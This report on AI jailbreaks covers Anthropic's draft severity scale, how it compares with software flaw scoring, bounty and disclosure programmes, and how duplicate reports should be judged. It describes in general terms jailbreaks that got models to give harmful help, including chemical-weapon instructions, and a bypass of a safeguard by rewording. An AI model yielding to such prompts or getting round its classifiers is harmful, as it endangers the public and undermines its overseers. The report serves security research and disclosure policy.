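The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4, for example, to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to help with a standard database attack that common tutorials already explain.

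Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the levels behave roughly like logarithms. This gives a reason for adding the scores, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth) = log(gain) + log(breadth)

A jailbreak that helps twice as much with twice as many tasks would be four times as serious. A sum of logarithmic scores can reflect this, but it cannot represent a jailbreak that adds nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Without the special rule for capability gain, a useless jailbreak could get a high rating just by being public and easy to use.

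Adding scores also lets one criterion make up for another. A famous, simple and broad jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly could receive a higher total than a secret one used to find a single catastrophic flaw. To avoid underrating the second kind, Anthropic lets assessors raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if one output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it much more dangerous.

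### How the same jailbreak can lose its importance

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's capability gain depends on timing. Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool or model could, would have produced a large gain. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw produces no gain and is CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

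Something similar could happen to a single jailbreak in a few months. Suppose Tern Security finds and confidentially reports a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to detect a kind of flaw no other tool can. In May somebody leaks the jailbreak to a forum. In September another company releases a free scanner that detects the same flaws just as well.

| Criterion | March: confidential | May: on a forum | September: free scanner exists |
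|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth | Medium | Medium | No need to score |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High | No need to score |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full | No need to score |
| Result | Provisional level from the total | Higher total, so perhaps a higher level | CJS-0 |

If nobody had published the exploit before March, Tern's claim to have discovered it is equally valid on all three dates. The exploit's severity rises in May and disappears in September, though neither the prompt nor the chatbot has changed. Assessors should therefore date a severity rating, as they would a success rate, and name the tools they used for comparison.

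The scale would also have made the argument over Fable 5 more precise. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique had no capability gain and would be CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If Sacks was right that it gave access to Mythos's abilities, its capability gain was high. Both sides could have settled much of this disagreement by comparing how Fable 5 and the weaker models did on a set of difficult flaws.

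### Lessons from scoring software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has long given security teams a common scale, from 0 to 10, for rating ordinary software flaws. Anthropic cites it as the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack. Resilient Cyber, a software security newsletter, supports a standard for jailbreaks but warns against repeating a mistake made with CVSS. Many organisations used the score alone to decide which flaws to repair first, although it leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. Research cited in the newsletter found that this method was no better than picking flaws at random.

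Security specialists have since developed other systems to make up for this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization is a procedure for deciding how urgently to act. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now uses this procedure instead of CVSS scores when telling federal agencies what to repair.

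Anthropic's draft includes some of what CVSS scores left out, since ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. But its four criteria do not cover how a model is deployed. As the newsletter Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's servers by itself than on a customer-service chatbot. A developer cannot know how every customer has set up its model, so it makes sense for the developer to rate the technique and for customers to adjust the rating. Resilient Cyber doubts that customers will do so, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustments to CVSS scores.

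Software developers can often correct a flaw without taking anything away from legitimate users, but the classifier Anthropic used to block Amazon's jailbreak technique also stops harmless work. A decision about how to respond to a jailbreak therefore depends on both its severity and how much harmless work the fix would block.

### Who should set the scale

Anthropic published the draft just after a damaging dispute over its own product, and the draft's central criterion is the one Anthropic had relied on in its defence. Resilient Cyber argues that companies that rate their own models on a scale they own will face the same doubts as software vendors who score their own flaws. Anthropic did draft the scale with competitors, including the company whose researchers had reported the jailbreak, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models and benefit from low ratings. The rule against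 lowering a level limits favouritism only at the last step, so a company could still score its own jailbreaks leniently, above all by deciding that capability gain is zero.

The objection is stronger against companies rating jailbreaks of their own models than against the criteria, because an independent tester could use the same four criteria and reach a different rating. CNAS proposed on 26 June that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, do the rating. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge it on four criteria similar to Anthropic's.

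| CNAS criterion | Closest criterion in Anthropic's draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Breadth of capability gain | CNAS also counts subjects other than cyberattacks |
| Unlocks | Capability gain | CNAS asks how dangerous the content is as well as whether it was already available |
| Diffusion | Discoverability | CNAS includes how many people could reproduce the jailbreak |
| Depth | None | CNAS considers whether the jailbreak survives long conversations and long tasks that the model carries out by itself |

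It is also useful to measure a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long tasks involving tools within days. An attacker who wants a model to carry out an operation, and not just answer a question, needs the extended version. Government assessment also has drawbacks. In June the government was a party to the dispute, and according to Kahn, an official told Axios that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". A rating from officials with such suspicions might be no more persuasive than one from Anthropic.

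Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to an industry body, and suggests merging it with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security foundation OWASP has been developing for AI flaws of all kinds. The system was at version 0.8 when the newsletter appeared, and the newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and discloses this. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders, so the project is not fully independent of AI companies, but they would share control with government agencies and outside researchers.

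### The problem of a moving baseline

When a jailbreak is rated by what it adds to existing tools, the same behaviour becomes less serious as those tools improve. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, observes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. If Schneier is right that other models catch up within months, many jailbreaks rated severe will lose that rating within months. This helps anyone deciding what to fix first, because a company can work on other problems instead of spending a week blocking help that a free scanner already gives.

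But the baseline can also move because another company is careless. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, capability gain falls for jailbreaks of every other model, even though the world is more dangerous. Each company could then truthfully say that its own jailbreaks add nothing, and none would have a reason to improve its safeguards first. The scale's defenders can answer that it was meant to measure one jailbreak, not the total danger. This is reasonable as long as governments don't treat a low rating as evidence that the ability itself is harmless.

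The result can also depend on the choice of baseline. An assessor must decide whether to count what other models do only after being jailbroken. If those answers count, each successful jailbreak makes the next one look less serious. Anthropic used a stricter comparison in June, when it said that other models could find Amazon's flaws without a jailbreak. The assessor should also compare cost and speed. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can still be severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money that a harmful task requires, even though other tools could eventually complete the task.

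### Use of the scale since July

Anthropic said in June that it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start work on preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

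As of early December 2026, the scale still appears to be a draft, with no sign that a government or another developer has formally adopted it, but Anthropic has begun to use its terms. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the draft's name for CJS-4, so a jailbreak at CJS-3 would not contradict this. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, before Anthropic added the classifier for Amazon's technique. It defines a false alarm as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block, which may exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a safety margin.

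## Reporting a jailbreak and settling who found it first

Many of the people who find jailbreaks don't work for the company that makes the chatbot. They can report directly to the company, enter a paid bounty program, go through a coordinator that contacts several companies at once, or simply publish the jailbreak. The choice affects who gets money and credit, and how easily anyone can later establish who found the jailbreak first.

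### The routes open to a finder

Finders can report a jailbreak directly only if the company has a channel for it. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 rules give an email address for them and ask for enough detail to reproduce the problem. At the end of June, Anthropic opened a better-developed channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may tell other affected companies. They may also publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

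OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that jailbreaks in general are out of scope and that it periodically runs private campaigns for them.

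Google has no such programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. It relies on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a bad answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply. The email included partly redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

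Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear lawsuits, in which a record of a reported danger could help prove negligence. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024. It is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also explain the silence, and nothing in the xAI case shows which explanation is right.

Finders also take a risk by testing, because trying to obtain harmful output breaks the companies' usage policies. A private bounty removes this risk for the people it admits. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same classifiers customers face, provided they use it only for authorised testing.

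A coordinator is useful if a jailbreak affects several companies. The CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes each report to the affected companies, gives them time to respond, and then publishes a notice. For the Inception jailbreak, it gave five companies 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X only 17. It could not make any of them respond. In July 2026 researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process.

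A finder can publish without anyone's permission, and publication gives the claim a clear public date. But it also lets anyone misuse the jailbreak before the company has had a chance to respond.

### What the bounties count as new

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak". Its rules define a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". This is stricter than either definition in the company's papers on its classifiers. In practice, participants must get answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic grades for detail and accuracy against a private rubric. Anthropic does not explain what "novel" means or how it treats duplicates.

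OpenAI's test is more concrete. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened to applicants in April 2026, required a single prompt that answered all five of its biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first person to do this would receive $25,000, and partial successes might earn less. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

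| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Test of priority or novelty | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Detailed answers to a set of questions | $35,000 | "Novel", in Anthropic's judgement | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI, biology | One prompt that answers all five questions (April rules) | $50,000, up from $25,000 | First to succeed (April rules) | No prompts, answers or findings |
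| Anthropic, cyber | A cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 | None | No prize to compete for | The findings, once the timing is agreed |

The first person to succeed doesn't necessarily have a new method. Under OpenAI's April terms, someone could have won with an old forum prompt that still worked, while a person who succeeded a day later with a new method would have missed the full reward. Anthropic's requirement is closer to a test of novelty, but outsiders can't see how the company applies it.

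One stated aim of Anthropic's programme is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks, but Anthropic advertises the reward for novel ones. Someone who notices a dangerous prompt on a forum may therefore earn nothing by reporting it, and has a reason to reword it and present it as original. Reporting a public jailbreak could still be very valuable, because any attacker can use it.

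A bounty award is also poor public evidence that a jailbreak is new, since participants can't disclose what they found without the company's consent. Some awards may not concern a product that customers have used. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an earlier round that tested classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic may also use or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

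*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic and its partners also planned to agree on a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". This would make the rewards easier to compare, but the companies would still need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same.

### When two reports are duplicates

Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws is a possible model. Anthropic rewards only the first report it receives, and only if it can fully reproduce the flaw, so a vague early report can lose to a complete later one. It pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May it was working on a general fix for one kind of flaw in its programming tool, Claude Code, and warned that it would probably close further reports of that kind as duplicates if the fix would cover them. A finder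 could therefore be told that a flaw was a duplicate even if nobody had reported it before.

Two jailbreak reports could be called duplicates because they contain the same text, exploit the same weakness or need the same fix. Suppose a company receives four reports through a private programme, and the improved output classifier it builds after the first happens to block all four jailbreaks.

| Report | Same text | Same weakness | Same fix |
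|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January: role play with translation | First | First | First |
| 6 March: Tern's exploit, the same techniques in other words | New | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| 20 March: the January prompt with another forbidden request | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| 2 April: a long conversation using neither technique | New | New | Duplicate |

Comparing the text of jailbreaks is easy to do consistently, but it rewards people for rewording. If SpaceXAI paid OpenAI's rate of $50,000 for each of the 385 universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues' expert combinations produced on Grok 4.5, it would owe $19.25 million, much of it for the same techniques in different arrangements. Comparing the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit avoids this problem, but two honest assessors may disagree because nobody fully understands why a given prompt works.

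An advantage of comparing fixes is that a company can test for duplicates by blocking the first jailbreak and checking whether the second still works. But the answer depends on how broad the fix is. A very broad classifier would make unrelated jailbreaks count as duplicates, as happens to the April report. If the company had blocked only the January prompt's exact wording, Tern's exploit would count as new. The fairest approach is probably to use the weakness to decide who deserves credit and the fix to decide what the company still has to do.

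Tern can't check any of these decisions. The company may reply that it received the same jailbreak in January, but Tern can't see that report, and the person who filed it may be under an NDA. The company could give Tern the date and a hash of the earlier prompt, but a hash can't show that two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness, so an independent reviewer would have to read both.

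Even an honest reviewer with access to the company's files could determine only who reported the jailbreak to the company first. In Tern's case, a forum user had posted the same combination the previous July, so neither Tern nor the January finder was the first to discover it. A fair credit line would name the first known publication and the first private report separately.

### A withheld jailbreak and two disputed fixes

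Pliny the Liberator, who had quickly claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5, announced another in July 2026 that he said worked on all models, but withheld the method. No company or independent tester seems to have publicly confirmed it. If the claim is true, there was good reason not to post the prompt, but without it outsiders can't tell whether the method is new. Publishing a hash of the prompt and letting an independent tester try it privately would make the claim more credible without revealing the method.

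Mindgard reported its ChatGPT jailbreak to OpenAI. The image prompt it used was a slight variation on a known template, so the dispute is about OpenAI's response rather than who found it first. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on an article in Futurism, says Mindgard at first received only an automatic reply, and OpenAI acted only after Mindgard approached the BBC. OpenAI said it had looked into the pattern and added safeguards against such requests. Mindgard then got past the new safeguards with minimal changes to the wording.

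The order of events suggests that press attention made a difference, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI could have been working on a fix since the original report. The second bypass shows that OpenAI had blocked something narrower than the underlying weakness. If Mindgard reported the altered prompt, a programme that compared fixes would count it as new, while one that compared weaknesses would call it a duplicate, even though OpenAI still had a problem to solve.

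The third dispute concerns Inception, one of the two jailbreaks in the CERT notice of April 2025. David Kuszmar, who reported it, argued in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July 2026 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that his exploits worked on nearly all major models and that companies should slow deployment and be more open (Kuszmar, 2026). According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of his later complaint, he had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he tried Inception again and found Claude still vulnerable to the same prompts. He says that even a very basic blocklist would have stopped them, and that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

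That account appeared on 5 December 2026, and Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly. It omits details that any retest would need, including which Claude model Kuszmar used, through which interface, and what the answers contained. "Resolved" could mean that Anthropic had blocked the prompts on the models it was selling at the time. A fix for one model may not carry over to its successors, especially if the company does not retest old jailbreaks on each new release. The answers might also fall outside the subjects that Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover. None of these possibilities would excuse ignoring a report, but some are much worse than others.

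If Kuszmar is right, the finding matters because Anthropic had the exact text of the exploit for more than a year and a half, and blocking known text is the easiest kind of defence. CERT Coordination Center thanks Kuszmar for reporting Inception and Jacob Liddle for reporting the other jailbreak, but it does not say that either was the first to have the idea. *DeepInception* had described a very similar method in 2023.

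### Whether to publish the prompt

Publishing a jailbreak lets other people repeat the test, compare the prompt with earlier ones and build defences against it. A company that has ignored a private report may also respond to a public one, as seems to have happened to Mindgard. But attackers can read the published prompt too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help it make weapons and plan attacks. They want far more openness than companies now allow, but still think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before it has been fixed.

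In 2023, Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their preliminary results, then published their explanation of why jailbreaks work but left out the prompts for the strongest attacks. The explanation proved more useful than the prompts would have been, because the models they tested are long obsolete. But someone who wants credit for finding a particular exploit has to reveal more detail than researchers presenting a general theory do.

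| What the finder releases | What outsiders can check | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement | Its date | A hint that a jailbreak exists |
| A hash and an independent tester's results | That the jailbreak works | Little more than from the announcement |
| A general description of the idea | Whether the idea was already public | A direction to search in |
| The full prompt | The exact wording, and whether it still works | A jailbreak they can use until it is blocked |

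The third option is usually enough to judge novelty, since most disputes are about the idea, not the wording. But the description must be fairly specific, because "role play" would match thousands of earlier prompts. A precise account of how the exploit works, however, could be nearly as useful to an attacker as the prompt. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the finder may have to let a trusted reviewer make the comparison and accept that the public can't verify that the jailbreak is new.

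Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually publish it safely once customers have installed the fix. Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely because a fix may stop only one wording, and a prompt that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Publishing the blocked prompt then gives attackers a good starting point. But if the jailbreak is already on a popular forum, leaving it out of a paper mostly hinders defenders and people checking for earlier versions.

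Secrecy imposed by a company has its own risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. They add that many jailbreakers publish on X because the alternative is an NDA with no end date. They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". OpenAI's general bug bounty was less restrictive in 2024. It required confidentiality, but the company aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report.

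Under these rules, many finders must choose between money and credit. The biology bounties pay well but restrict publication, while Anthropic's cyber channel permits publication but pays nothing. A researcher building a career may prefer the cyber channel. Someone with a jailbreak to sell has little reason to use it, so it does not address Anthropic's own concern about the black market.

### The AI Frontiers proposal

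In their August 2026 article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each company could make now and, later, a new organisation to handle reports for all of them. Companies would still use NDAs to protect full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies about it. Each company would publish its criteria for severity and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would count the decision in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Companies would also share jailbreak data, using an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged among its members.

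The new organisation would work much like CERT. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the companies and help them publish. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

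Google says it has no disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term research. If so, this plan's embargo of a few months may end before any fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in under three weeks, though with more false alarms, while OpenAI's fix for Mindgard's jailbreak failed after small changes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that NDAs should allow a general description but keep the prompt confidential. Applying the same rule when an embargo ends would reduce the danger if the fix is late or incomplete.

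An organisation that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would also be an obvious target for thieves, and prompts could leak from any company it notified. The proposal calls for secure handling and identity checks, which reduce these risks but don't remove them. For the most dangerous material, the organisation could send each company only the prompts that work on that company's models.

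The scheme would also depend on companies that may not want to take part. If fear of lawsuits discourages them from acknowledging reports, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, a central record of severity and repair times would give them more to fear. A voluntary scheme might attract mainly the companies with the best safeguards. Funding could also be a problem, because the companies would pay the bounties and help write the grading standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have interests of their own, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation is paid to test models, but anyone can check the NDA terms they object to.

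Their article does not set out a rule for duplicates, though the organisation would need one to share out credit and bounties. It could apply such a rule better than any single company, because it could compare reports about every participating developer's models. Someone running an automated search like the one by Timm and colleagues could send it hundreds of closely related jailbreaks in a day, so paying for each prompt would be unworkable. Unless companies handed over their old reports, a jailbreak that looked new to the organisation in its first years might already have been reported to one of them.
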